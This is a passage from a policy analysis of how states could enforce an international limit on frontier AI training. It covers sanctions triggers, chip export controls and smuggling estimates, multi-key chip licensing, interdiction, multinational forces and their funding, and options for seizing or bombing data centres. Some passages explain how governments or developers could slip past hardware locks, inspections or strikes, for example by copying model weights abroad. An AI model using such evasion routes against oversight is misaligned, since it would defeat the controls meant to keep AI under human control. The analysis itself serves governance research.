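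An AI agreement should set a stricter trigger for sanctions than Resolution 2231 did in 2015, when a participant only had to believe that Iran had seriously broken the deal. Given the false claims about Iraq's weapons, the trigger should be a finding by the agreement's technical inspectors or proof that a state has refused to admit them. The Iranian procedure was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, which left the three European governments only weeks to use it. An AI version would be better without an expiry date, since a deadline can push governments to act while talks are still going on.

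All five permanent members accepted snapback in 2015 because it applied to Iran and not to them. If it covered the United States and China, each would give the other the power to trigger UN sanctions against it. They might well agree to snapback for every other country and exempt themselves.

### Controls on chips and chip-making equipment

Sanctions take time to change a government's mind, but a chip embargo can limit what that government is able to do. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Under its rules, a chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. Since 2023, any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China, as have some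 slower chips with high performance per unit of area.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but runs finished models well because it has fast memory. The American government restricted the H20 too in April 2025, then relented in July. In January 2026 it began to consider licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000, including the H200, which it would almost certainly have refused to license before.

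Controls on equipment have been steadier. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell China its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments added licence requirements for other chip-making tools, and in December 2024 the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory.

These controls serve national advantage and were not designed to enforce a common limit. China can't regain access to the restricted chips by accepting inspections, while the United States has loosened its rules in return for commercial concessions. Governments asked to join a cap on AI would have reason to wonder whether their access to chips would depend on complying with it.

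### How many chips get through

Smugglers buy chips through front companies, often in Southeast Asia, and ship them to China with false papers. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the previous three months.

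Court cases give firmer but smaller figures, because they cover only what investigators found. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and prosecutors allege that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

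A front company can also deceive the chip manufacturer. In 2024 TSMC discovered that processors it had made for another Chinese customer were ending up in AI chips sold by Huawei, which is under American sanctions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported an estimate of over two million such processors.

How serious this leakage is depends on the limit states want to enforce. If 140,000 smuggled chips were all as fast as an H100 and were in one place, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in five hours and 10^26 in three weeks. In practice, the chips are spread among many buyers, but even CNAS's lowest estimate, 10,000 chips, is enough for the three-day run described earlier. Smuggling on the scale of 2024 could therefore defeat a cap at 10^24 FLOP, but a developer who relied on it to compete with the largest American projects would be slowed down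 rather than stopped.

Enforcement against the smugglers was weak. No public authority kept a register of who owned which chip, and in 2025 the American agency responsible for the controls reportedly had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Better enforcement would surely catch more smuggling, but nobody knows how much more.

### Trading access for inspection

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using the export controls to offer countries chips in exchange for regulation and monitoring. His Secure Chips Agreement follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes exports of nuclear material conditional on IAEA safeguards. A new International AI Agency would certify countries that regulate their large training runs and admit monitors. Only certified countries could import advanced AI chips in quantity,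 and a country that later complied could regain access.

Belfield would build this in stages. Each chip would first get a unique identity number in a register, which could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Sellers would then record every transfer, and the last registered holder would be responsible for any chip that disappeared. Auditors would check a random sample. Later chips would carry security features such as location checks, and in the last stage the agreement would cut off countries outside the system.

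Only a few suppliers would need to join the agreement. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He also expects chips to be hard to stockpile, since new generations soon make old ones outdated.

That argument works for countries that want to compete at the frontier, but less well for a fixed cap, because a government that already owns 10,000 H100s can exceed 10^24 FLOP without newer chips. The agreement would have more influence over future frontier projects than over existing chips, which states would have to find and register separately.

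Belfield raises the objections that his agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, divide countries into haves and have-nots as the nuclear treaty does, and add to tension with China. He answers that export controls already create the same incentives and that smuggling was small. The later estimates make this answer, written in September 2024, much harder to accept. He is right that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access, but each chip the United States sells to China without inspections makes this offer less valuable.

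The MIRI draft contains a similar bargain but is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips, because a country could join, build its own factories and then withdraw. Its Executive Council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips to prevent stockpiling.

The draft lets non-members rent chips located in member countries. Scher and colleagues accept this because those chips would be supervised, but say members could ban such rentals if necessary. Existing American controls leave a wider gap, because Chinese companies have been able to rent restricted chips in foreign data centres where no inspector monitors what they train.

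### Stopping shipments

In December 2002, Spanish forces boarded the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea and found North Korean missiles on their way to Yemen. They had to let the ship go because no law allowed them to seize the cargo. Five months later, the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which states promise to stop and search shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials. More than 100 states have endorsed it.

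The initiative is not a treaty and creates no new right to board ships. On the high seas, a navy normally needs consent from the state where a ship is registered before boarding it. The United States has therefore signed agreements to get that consent quickly from countries such as Panama and Liberia, which register much of the world's merchant fleet. A government can also search a ship in its own port, or ask the owner to send the ship to a port.

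Governments stopped the BBC China this way in October 2003. American and British intelligence had learned that the German-owned ship was carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from Dubai to Libya. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network had ordered the parts from a factory in Malaysia. At the German government's request, the owner diverted the ship to Taranto in Italy, where officials removed five containers. They missed another, which reached Libya in March 2004.

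Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December. It had been negotiating in secret with Britain and the United States since March, so the seizure was not the only reason. American officials have also disagreed about whether the operation was part of the initiative or would have happened without it. The operation found the parts through intelligence rather than by searching ships at random.

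States could extend the initiative to AI chips by adding them to the goods it covers. The Security Council could go further and authorise inspections. UN sanctions measures include maritime interdiction, and off Somalia the Council has allowed states to inspect ships suspected of carrying charcoal or bomb components that also have ordinary uses. But AI servers often travel by air, and states can't board a plane in flight, so they would need help from the airports where it lands.

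| What the violator wants to move | How it travels | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Air or sea freight | Customs and interdiction, usually after a tip |
| Advanced lithography machines | Dozens of containers | Export licences, customs and interdiction |
| Model weights | A network or a small drive | Almost nothing once someone has a copy |
| Rented computing power | Only data crosses the border | The cloud provider, by closing the account |

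Even for chips, interdiction is better at exposing a project than at depriving it of hardware. Suppose a government smuggles 10,000 chips in 50 equal shipments, each with an independent 5% chance of being caught. It can expect to lose about 500 chips, which it can replace. But the chance that at least one shipment is caught is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, and a single seized server could lead investigators to the buyer.

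Customs officers cannot intercept rented computing power, but in some ways it is the easiest kind to deny. The provider can cut off a customer within minutes if it knows who the customer is and its government tells it to act. To make this possible, cloud companies would have to check the identity of large customers and look for jobs split between several accounts.

### Chips that need several keys

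A trade embargo does little about chips that have already arrived. Some researchers want to build chips that run only with regularly renewed permission from several states. A security processor on each chip would hold those states' public keys. Before the current licence expired, the data centre would send the states the chip's identity number and a fresh random number, which would prevent the owner from reusing an old licence. Each state that agreed would sign the request with its secret key. The chip would check the signatures and run until the new licence expired. Without enough signatures, it would slow down or stop.

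If a chip needs signatures from k of n states, any n − k + 1 of them can shut it down by refusing to sign. With two states and two required signatures, either can stop the other's chips. If four of five states must sign, any two can stop a chip. As with snapback, states could enforce limits without a majority or a vote.

The length of the licence also matters. A cluster of 10,000 H100s with a week's licence could perform 2.4 × 10^24 operations before it stopped, so licences would have to last less than three days to keep the cluster below the MIRI limit.

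The technology is not ready. Belfield puts such features in the third of his four stages because engineers still have to develop them and build them into future chips. Scher and colleagues think that current hardware probably has weaknesses that would let owners evade remote monitoring, and until that changes they want inspectors on site or the chips switched off. Some of the parts exist, such as AI chips' ability to prove cryptographically that they are genuine, and in late 2025 Nvidia was preparing optional software that reports where its chips are. But a lock that resists ordinary hackers may not resist a government that owns the chips and can take them apart in a laboratory.

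Existing chips lack such locks, and adding reliable ones to millions of chips would be difficult. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so most would eventually be replaced, but a government planning to cheat would keep its old ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* therefore treats shared keys as a favourable case and doesn't assume they will be available. Without shared keys, it expects great powers to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation.

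Buyers may also reject chips with built-in locks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have any, since hackers could use them too. A Chinese company would be especially reluctant to buy a chip that Washington could turn off in a trade dispute. It might accept one if Beijing could turn off American chips too, but then the United States would have to trust China with the power to shut down much of the American AI industry.

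### Companies and individuals

Since private companies develop most frontier AI, states could also punish them directly. The EU's AI Act already allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI. The fixed sum is small compared with the cost of a $300 million cluster, but 7% of turnover would hurt a large company. Such fines would have little effect on a secret laboratory backed by a government.

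Pearce worries in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that a company could break the rules in one country and profit from the result in another. To prevent this, he suggests learning from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. He calls it the leading example of an international body that enforces obligations on private persons rather than states.

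He recommends two of its principles for an AI tribunal. The first is complementarity, under which the court takes a case only if national courts are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly, so the tribunal could leave most cases to domestic law. The second is cooperation, which requires member states to hand over suspects and evidence. That would help when a company has its headquarters in one country, its engineers in a second and its data centre in a third.

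Pearce doesn't claim that the International Criminal Court itself should try AI developers. It has no jurisdiction over companies, many people would consider the crimes it now tries far worse than an oversized training run, and he thinks states are unlikely to give it the power. The United States, China and Russia also don't belong to the court. Its members could add a new crime, but it would bind only those that accepted the change. The court has no police either. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023, but Mongolia, a member, didn't arrest him when he visited in September 2024. The idea of complementarity is still useful for an AI treaty, but the prospect of arrest would mainly deter people who want to travel.

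The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would instead require each member to punish banned research under national law, severely enough to deter it. It cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which provided for fines and prison for disclosing nuclear secrets. A footnote suggests that states might even treat deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Sanctions on individual researchers can backfire, since a visa ban keeps a scientist at home with the project that other states want her to leave.

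The draft's commentary also mentions a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center. Founded in 1994, it gave former Soviet nuclear scientists paid civilian work so that they wouldn't sell their skills. Top AI researchers earn far more, but there are few of them. Paying 500 of them $2 million a year each to work on something else would cost $1 billion a year.

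## How multinational forces are raised, commanded and paid for

If sanctions and payments fail, the Security Council can authorise force, as it did in Resolution 678, but states still have to find troops, a commander and money. They have done this in four main ways.

| | Who commands | Who pays | Who may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN peacekeeping | A UN commander, under the Secretary-General | All UN members, on a fixed scale | Troop contributors, but not payers |
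| Coalition under a lead nation | Mostly the lead nation | Each participant, plus allies who give the leader money | Anyone |
| Force with a voluntary fund | A commander whom the partner states choose | Willing donors | Anyone |
| Standing alliance, such as NATO | A permanent joint command, on terms that all members accept | Each member for its own forces, plus a small common budget | Any member can sit out an operation, or leave the treaty at a year's notice |

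On paper, UN peacekeeping has the most reliable funding. The General Assembly approved about $5.4 billion for the year from July 2025 and divided the bill among all members, mostly by income, with a surcharge for the five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States owes about 26% and China about 24%. Countries that send troops receive a little over $1,400 a month for each soldier, which helps to explain why Nepal, Rwanda and Bangladesh supply so many of them.

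These contributions are compulsory, but the UN cannot force members to pay. The only penalty is that a member owing two years' worth can lose its vote in the General Assembly. In October 2025, UN officials announced they would send home about a quarter of all peacekeepers, some 13,000 to 14,000 people, mainly because the United States had not paid.

Governments can withdraw troops even faster than money. In April 1994, at the start of the genocide in Rwanda, Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its contingent, the best equipped in the force, and the Security Council then cut the force from about 2,500 to 270. A government defending a banned AI project could try to break up a multinational force in the same way, by attacking the contingent whose public was least willing to accept losses.

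### The Gulf War of 1991

The United States supplied about 540,000 troops to the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait and led it, although the Arab contingents served under a Saudi general. The Pentagon estimated that the war cost about $61 billion on top of normal pay and upkeep. Other countries pledged about $54 billion of this, or 88%, and paid almost all of it. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait together gave nearly $33 billion, Japan $10 billion, Germany $6.6 billion and the United Arab Emirates $4.1 billion.

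The large donors had strong reasons to pay. Iraq had occupied Kuwait and had an army on the Saudi border. Japan and Germany needed a stable oil market, and the US Congress was pressing them to contribute, but their governments read their constitutions as barring them from sending soldiers to fight.

The United States also gave and withheld money to build the coalition. It forgave Egypt about $7 billion of military debt, and Egypt sent one of the larger contingents. After Yemen voted against authorising force, the United States cut off most of its aid to Yemen, about $70 million a year.

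An AI coalition might struggle to raise money this way. In 1990 the richest donors were also the most directly threatened, and the lead nation already had the army it needed. Until it succeeds, a hidden training run threatens everyone only a little, so no government has the same reason to pay as Kuwait did.

### Haiti and Gaza

The Security Council authorised a Multinational Security Support mission in October 2023 to help Haiti's police fight the gangs that control most of the capital. According to *Securing America's Near Abroad* (Shell, 2026), many people considered an American-led force politically toxic because of past US interventions, and a UN peacekeeping mission also met resistance. Kenya therefore led the mission and supplied most of the personnel, while the United States and Canada provided most of the money and logistics. The mission was supposed to have 2,500 members but stayed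 at around 1,000.

Governments disagreed about who was to blame. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Transition of Multinational Security Support Mission in Haiti* (2025) records the Council's meeting on 30 September 2025. The American delegate said the mission had failed for lack of "true burden-sharing". China's delegate answered that "a certain country", plainly the United States, had forgotten its promise of sustained funding and owed $800 million in peacekeeping contributions. Russia's delegate blamed donors who had not kept their pledges.

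At that meeting the Council voted 12–0, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining, to turn the mission into a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,550 people. Under its *Resolution 2793* (2025), voluntary donors still pay for the personnel. But a new UN office, which draws on compulsory peacekeeping contributions, provides food, fuel, transport and medical care and reimburses countries for their equipment. Seven partner states, including the United States, Canada and Kenya, set the strategy, look for troops and money, and choose the commander.

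The first troops, from Chad, arrived in April 2026. By then, governments had offered more than the 5,500 soldiers and police planned for the force, and the UN envoy expected all of them in Haiti by the end of the year, according to AP's *Haiti's new UN-backed gang-fighting force exceeds funding expectations* (2026). In October, a year after the vote, the force had 2,181 members, according to figures from the Dominican foreign minister in ABC Color's *Cinco fuerzas nacionales y extranjeras enfrentan a las bandas armadas en Haití* (2026). This was 40% of its planned strength.

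The amount of money the force has is unclear. Around the start of 2026, the Miami Herald reported $151.3 million in pledges to the trust fund, of which $113.2 million had arrived in cash. In April, AP reported pledges of more than $200 million, of which $59 million had been disbursed. In September, Scripps News's *UN puts new focus on containing Haiti's gang violence* reported pledges of over $110 million. These reports probably count different things, but all the totals are much smaller than the nearly $1 billion that the US State Department says the United States has put into Haiti's security under its last two presidents.

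The Haitian case also shows how easily a joint command can break down, even when the mandate names a single commander. On 18 October 2026, gangs ambushed four Salvadoran members of the force, who were still missing in late November. El Salvador responded by sending more than 2,000 of its own soldiers to look for them, so it had about as many troops in Haiti outside the joint force as the whole force had. A private military company founded by the American Erik Prince is also fighting the gangs on behalf of the Haitian government, according to Diario Libre's *Al menos seis miembros de bandas haitianas mueren en operación* (2026).

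In September 2026 the Council extended the Haiti mandate by only six months, to 31 March 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026). Short mandates guard against the abuses that followed the open-ended resolutions on Iraq, but a government that needs several months to train and equip a contingent may hesitate to start if the mandate could end soon after its troops arrive.

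The force for Gaza has made even less progress. The Council authorised an International Stabilization Force on 17 November 2025, to be funded voluntarily. In December, American officials hoped to send the first troops in January 2026, and Indonesia was prepared to deploy up to 20,000 for health and construction work, according to The Straits Times' *US aims for international Gaza force deployment in early 2026*. On 3 December 2026, the force's American commander said that a first contingent of up to 500 would enter within 60 days (Khaleej Times, *Multinational peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days*, 2026).

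Until then, the force was mainly a headquarters of up to 50 American officers and more than 15 from five other countries, plus the bases they had built, according to JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops*. *ISF forces to be based in Rafah* (Berman, 2026) reported that the force had formal troop agreements with only Morocco, Kosovo and Albania. The United States commands the force but will not send its own troops into Gaza.

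Hamas had not disarmed, and governments that might have sent soldiers were wary of having to disarm it by force. This was a bigger obstacle than lack of money. Israel controls access and approved the first contingent only in late November 2026. It says the force's sole mission is to disarm Hamas, while the Council's mandate also covers border security, aid deliveries and police training. A force enforcing limits on AI would face the same problem if its members disagreed about its job. For example, a country may be willing to guard a closed data centre but refuse to help capture one.

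### NATO

A standing alliance already has a headquarters when a crisis begins. NATO has permanent commands, common procedures and forces that train together. In June 2025 its members agreed to spend 5% of GDP a year on security by 2035, with at least 3.5% of GDP for core defence and up to 1.5% for related needs such as infrastructure and cyber security. The previous target, set in 2014, was 2% for defence, which only three members met that year.

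NATO members keep almost all of their defence spending under national control. The alliance's common budgets came to about €4.6 billion in 2025, around 0.3% of what members spent on defence. When NATO runs an operation, each country generally pays for the forces it sends, so a government that volunteers takes on the cost as well as the risk.

Higher defence spending does not guarantee that a country will take part in an operation. All 28 NATO members approved the Libyan operation in 2011, but the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, complained that fewer than half had joined it and fewer than a third were willing to carry out air strikes. NATO could supply trained troops and a working command to a force enforcing AI limits. But Russia and China would see a NATO operation against a data centre as an attack by a rival bloc, even if the Council had authorised it.

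### Removing Syria's chemical weapons

The closest precedent for an international effort to disarm an AI developer may be the removal of Syria's chemical weapons in 2013 and 2014. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) ran a joint mission to get the chemicals out of the country, and many states did part of the work.

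| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Taking the chemicals to the port of Latakia | Syria, with Russian armoured trucks and American containers and loading equipment |
| Carrying them by sea | Danish and Norwegian cargo ships |
| Protecting the ships | Denmark, Norway, Britain, Russia and China |
| Providing a port for transfer between ships | Italy |
| Destroying the chemicals and their waste | The United States at sea, and plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States |

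Governments were more willing to provide ships than to accept the chemicals. After public protests, Albania refused to let them be destroyed on its territory. The United States therefore installed equipment on a cargo ship, the Cape Ray, and used it in the Mediterranean to neutralise about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material. The last declared chemicals left Syria on 23 June 2014, more than four months late.

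The mission removed what Syria had declared. Syria agreed to cooperate, Russia and the United States both wanted the result, and each participant could contribute something it already had. But Syria had kept some of its capability. In April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint UN–OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, far more than Syria had declared.

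States could share the work of removing AI chips in much the same way. The servers for 10,000 H100s weigh about 160 tonnes, an eighth as much as Syria's declared chemicals, and are far safer to transport. But a developer could keep something back much more easily, by saving its model on a single drive.

### Why large allies pay more than their share

The United States complains about burden-sharing in both Haiti and NATO. In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser published a theory of why large allies bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Deterrence protects every member of an alliance, whether or not it contributes. Each country therefore weighs the cost of more defence against its own benefit and ignores the benefit to its allies.

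Suppose two allies want satellites to look for hidden data centres, and each satellite costs $100 million. The large ally gets 80% of the benefit because it has more to lose. Each extra satellite adds less benefit than the one before.

| Satellite | Benefit to both, $ million | Benefit to the large ally | Benefit to the small ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 480 | 120 |
| Second | 300 | 240 | 60 |
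| Third | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Fourth | 110 | 88 | 22 |

The small ally would buy one satellite if it were alone. But the large ally buys three for its own benefit, and a fourth is worth only $22 million to the small ally, so the small ally buys none. The large ally pays for all three satellites and gets 80% of the benefit. The alliance also has too few satellites, because a fourth is worth $110 million to the two allies together but neither will buy it alone.

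Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy was to divide the cost of each addition in proportion to each ally's benefit. If the large ally paid $80 million for the fourth satellite and the small ally $20 million, both would gain. The UN's fixed scale for peacekeeping works on a similar principle, as long as members pay.

NATO's spending in 1964 broadly fitted the theory. The United States spent about 9% of its national income on defence and Luxembourg less than 2%. Portugal, though poor, spent nearly 8% because it was fighting to keep its African colonies. Countries also spend more when they feel directly threatened. In 2025 Poland spent about 4.5% of its GDP on defence and the United States about 3.2%. A small state would likewise pay more towards an AI force if it gained something for itself, such as better protection against cyberattacks.

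### When one uncovered country is enough

In the satellite example, one ally can make up for another's failure to contribute. That is much harder when the aim is to prevent anyone anywhere from building a dangerous AI. Strict supervision in France does not stop a project in a country that has no supervision. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link problem. He imagined an island where each landowner builds part of a sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the protection everyone gets is

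P = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

where each x is the height of one owner's section.

Suppose 30 countries have enough chips and engineers for a forbidden project, and each independently has a 99% chance of preventing one on its territory. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^30, or 74%. If 29 of them raise their chance to 99.9% but the last has only a 50% chance, the chance that all succeed falls to 49%. The 29 would gain much more by helping that country than by improving their own controls.

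MIRI accepts that one incautious project outside its proposed agreement could undo the restraint of every member. It also expects small countries to hesitate over joining because monitoring costs more relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity. It therefore wants richer members to share the costs and would give newcomers access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses. Countries that stayed out could not sell AI services to members.

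Paying reluctant countries to join can make sense even if they seem not to deserve it. Suppose monitoring would cost a small country $50 million a year, and it values the protection at only $10 million. It will need at least $40 million a year to join. If its absence exposes the other members to an expected loss of $1 billion a year, they should be willing to pay far more than that.

That also gives the small country a reason to hold out for several hundred million dollars, and others may copy it. The coalition could limit this by publishing a single payment formula for all countries, based on actual monitoring costs, and by paying each year only after a successful inspection. Chip controls would also weaken the small country's bargaining position, since the coalition has less reason to pay a country that can't get many chips. But as training methods improve, more countries will have enough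 chips to concern the coalition.

The record of such payments is mixed. From 1967, richer countries contributed about $100 million to a campaign against smallpox in poorer ones, because the disease could spread again from any country where it survived. Doctors recorded the last natural case in 1977. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors if it froze its plutonium programme, and South Korea and Japan agreed to pay for most of the reactors. Their joint organisation spent about $1.5 billion on the reactors but never finished them, because the deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The payments did help to stop plutonium production for eight years. A pause that long could be very valuable to an AI agreement, but the payers would have to expect cheating.

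Some parts of enforcement don't depend on the weakest country. One good intelligence service can find a hidden computing cluster on everyone's behalf, and one capable military could disable it. The largest powers may therefore provide these services without much help, while the coalition spends its money on getting other countries to accept inspectors.

### What an AI force would cost, and who could staff it

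Few countries could supply the specialists. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. Its figures for October 2025 are 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. Manufacturers have shipped far more chips since then, but most of the computing power is probably still in the United States and China.

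Soldiers from Chad or Nepal could guard a data centre, but they would need specialists to tell them whether its chips were training a forbidden model. If only American and Chinese specialists could do that, other countries would be risking their soldiers on the word of two rivals. Most would probably want their own experts before they sent troops.

Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They want mid-sized powers to pool money, chips and researchers to build their own frontier models. A strict cap would forbid those models, but the same countries could pool their resources to staff a joint inspectorate, at far lower cost.

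Idle data centres could easily cost more than the troops. Abecassis and colleagues cite a projection that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. If a halt left such a cluster unused and its hardware would have lasted five years, the loss would be about $4.1 billion a year, around twenty times the $200 million pledged for the Haiti force by April 2026. The loss could be smaller, because the MIRI draft lets existing models keep running and the owner could use some of the chips for that.

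Lost growth would probably be the largest cost, and it is the hardest to estimate. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If a cap lowered growth by half a percentage point a year, output would be $150 billion lower after one year and roughly 5% lower after ten. The loss might be much smaller if most of the benefit comes from using existing models better, or larger if new models would have sped up research across the economy.

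These costs would fall unevenly. The United States would lose most in total, while Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would lose sales of chips, memory and lithography machines. All three would have to cooperate for a chip embargo to work. After the UN embargo on Iraq in 1990, 21 countries asked the Security Council for help with their economic losses under Article 50 of the UN Charter, which entitles them only to consult the Council. Most of the money came from a separate group of donors, who concentrated on Egypt, Turkey and Jordan. An AI coalition should agree on compensation before it starts an embargo, because its key suppliers would have a lot of bargaining power afterwards.

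### MIRI's case for a wartime coalition

Governments would accept such costs only if they were very frightened. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) therefore argues that a defensive military coalition is a better model for an AI agreement than nuclear non-proliferation. Its main example is the Second World War, when Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union despite their hostility to communism. At its peak, the war cost the United States more than 40% of GDP a year. MIRI expects a halt to AI development to be much cheaper, but uses the comparison to show how much states will spend when they believe their survival is at stake.

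MIRI also points out that non-proliferation aims to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, whereas its draft would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from creating ASI. A coalition exists to defeat a threat, and its members can plan for what comes afterwards, as the Allies did in 1944 when they designed a new international monetary system at Bretton Woods while still fighting. MIRI similarly wants its halt to last only until researchers know how to build ASI safely.

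MIRI concedes that people could reasonably object that the threat from ASI is not clear, external or possible to defeat. It expects the threat to become clearer with time, but the history of the Second World War suggests that this is risky to rely on. Britain and France failed to reach an alliance in the summer of 1939 with the Soviet Union, which made a pact with Germany instead. The Soviet Union joined the fight against Hitler only after he invaded in June 1941, and the United States entered the war after the attack on Pearl Harbor that December. MIRI's examples are coalitions that did form, so they are weak evidence of how often rivals fail to unite in time. If governments wait for an AI equivalent of Pearl Harbor before uniting, they may be too late to prevent the harm.

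The objection that the threat comes from inside the coalition seems even more serious. Britain could not have gained Germany's power by leaving the alliance, but a member of an AI coalition might hope to gain a decisive advantage by building ASI itself. The members with the most chips and researchers would be both the main enforcers and the most likely violators. They would need to inspect each other continuously, which is closer to non-proliferation than to a wartime alliance. MIRI itself wants to keep many non-proliferation methods, including export controls and monitoring.

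The two models also differ in how long they last. The alliance of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union held for less than four years after Pearl Harbor, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. MIRI says that coalitions last only as long as the threat does and that its agreement might have to last for decades. A wartime coalition is the better model for why rivals would begin to cooperate and pay, but a poor one for keeping them together through twenty years in which nobody builds ASI and many voters start to doubt that anyone could.

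In one of MIRI's own examples, China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Both held back forces for the struggle they expected afterwards, and in January 1941 Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army while still at war with Japan. If the United States and China expected an AI halt to end, each would have a similar reason to keep its best researchers together and its chip factories ready.

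## What armed force could do to an AI project

A coalition with enough troops and money would still have to decide how to use them against a data centre. If the host government cooperates, a small unit may be enough. If it doesn't, the coalition would need far more force and might still miss copies of the model.

### Five tasks, from guarding to bombing

| Task | What it needs | What it stops | What it leaves |
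|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding inspectors | The host's consent and a small armed unit | Attacks by gangs or crowds | Obstruction by the host's own army |
| Sealing or removing chips with consent | Technicians and transport | Training on those chips | Undeclared chips and copied weights |
| Seizing a site without consent | Control of the air and roads, ground troops, technicians | All work at the site | Other sites, staff and copies elsewhere |
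| Disabling a site by cyber operation | Long preparation and a way into its systems | Work until the owner repairs the damage | Most of the hardware and any offline copies |
| Bombing a site | Aircraft or missiles and an exact location | Work until the owner rebuilds or moves | Staff, suppliers and copies elsewhere |

Guards help inspectors most where a government wants inspections but can't control its own territory, and would do little against a hostile state. In September 1991 UN inspectors in Baghdad found documents on Iraq's nuclear weapons programme and refused to give them up. Iraqi forces kept the 44 inspectors in a car park for four days. A platoon of guards could hardly have fought its way out of the capital. Under pressure from the Security Council and the threat of American military action, Iraq let the inspectors leave with the documents.

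Seals on switched-off chips reveal tampering but don't prevent it. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals on its nuclear facilities in December 2002 and expelled the inspectors within days. Removing equipment takes longer than sealing it but is harder to reverse. After Libya gave up its nuclear programme, the United States flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and components in January 2004, and a ship took more than 1,000 tonnes of equipment that March.

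Seizure without consent has a big advantage over bombing because specialists can examine the machines and perhaps learn where copies of the model went. But troops would have to hold the site for days or weeks within reach of the host's army. A raid that lasts an hour can only destroy equipment. In February 1943 Norwegian saboteurs blew up the equipment at Vemork, in occupied Norway, that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. They all escaped, but the plant was working again within months.

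The best-known cyber operation against a weapons programme is Stuxnet, a malicious program that the United States and Israel reportedly wrote. It destroyed roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran around 2009 and 2010, without killing anyone. Iran replaced them and kept enriching. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and it spread to computers far from Natanz. A similar operation against a data centre might stop a training run at a critical moment, but if only software were damaged, the owner could reinstall it and resume training.

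### Bombing a gigawatt data centre

A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, could run around 700,000 H100s. This assumes each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. The chips would cost about $22 billion at the prices in the MIRI draft and weigh more than 11,000 tonnes with their servers. Nobody could hide the buildings, cooling plant and power lines from satellites, or move them before an attack.

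At the speed assumed earlier, this centre would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in an hour, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 41 days. If a coalition bombed the centre on day 31, the run would be three-quarters complete.

The developer may have sent the weights abroad by then, since a terabyte of weights takes only minutes to send. To resume training elsewhere, the developer needs a larger snapshot that also records how the weights have recently been changing. At a typical 14 bytes per weight, a snapshot of a trillion-weight model fills 14 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can send that in a little over three hours, so a careful developer could store a snapshot abroad every day.

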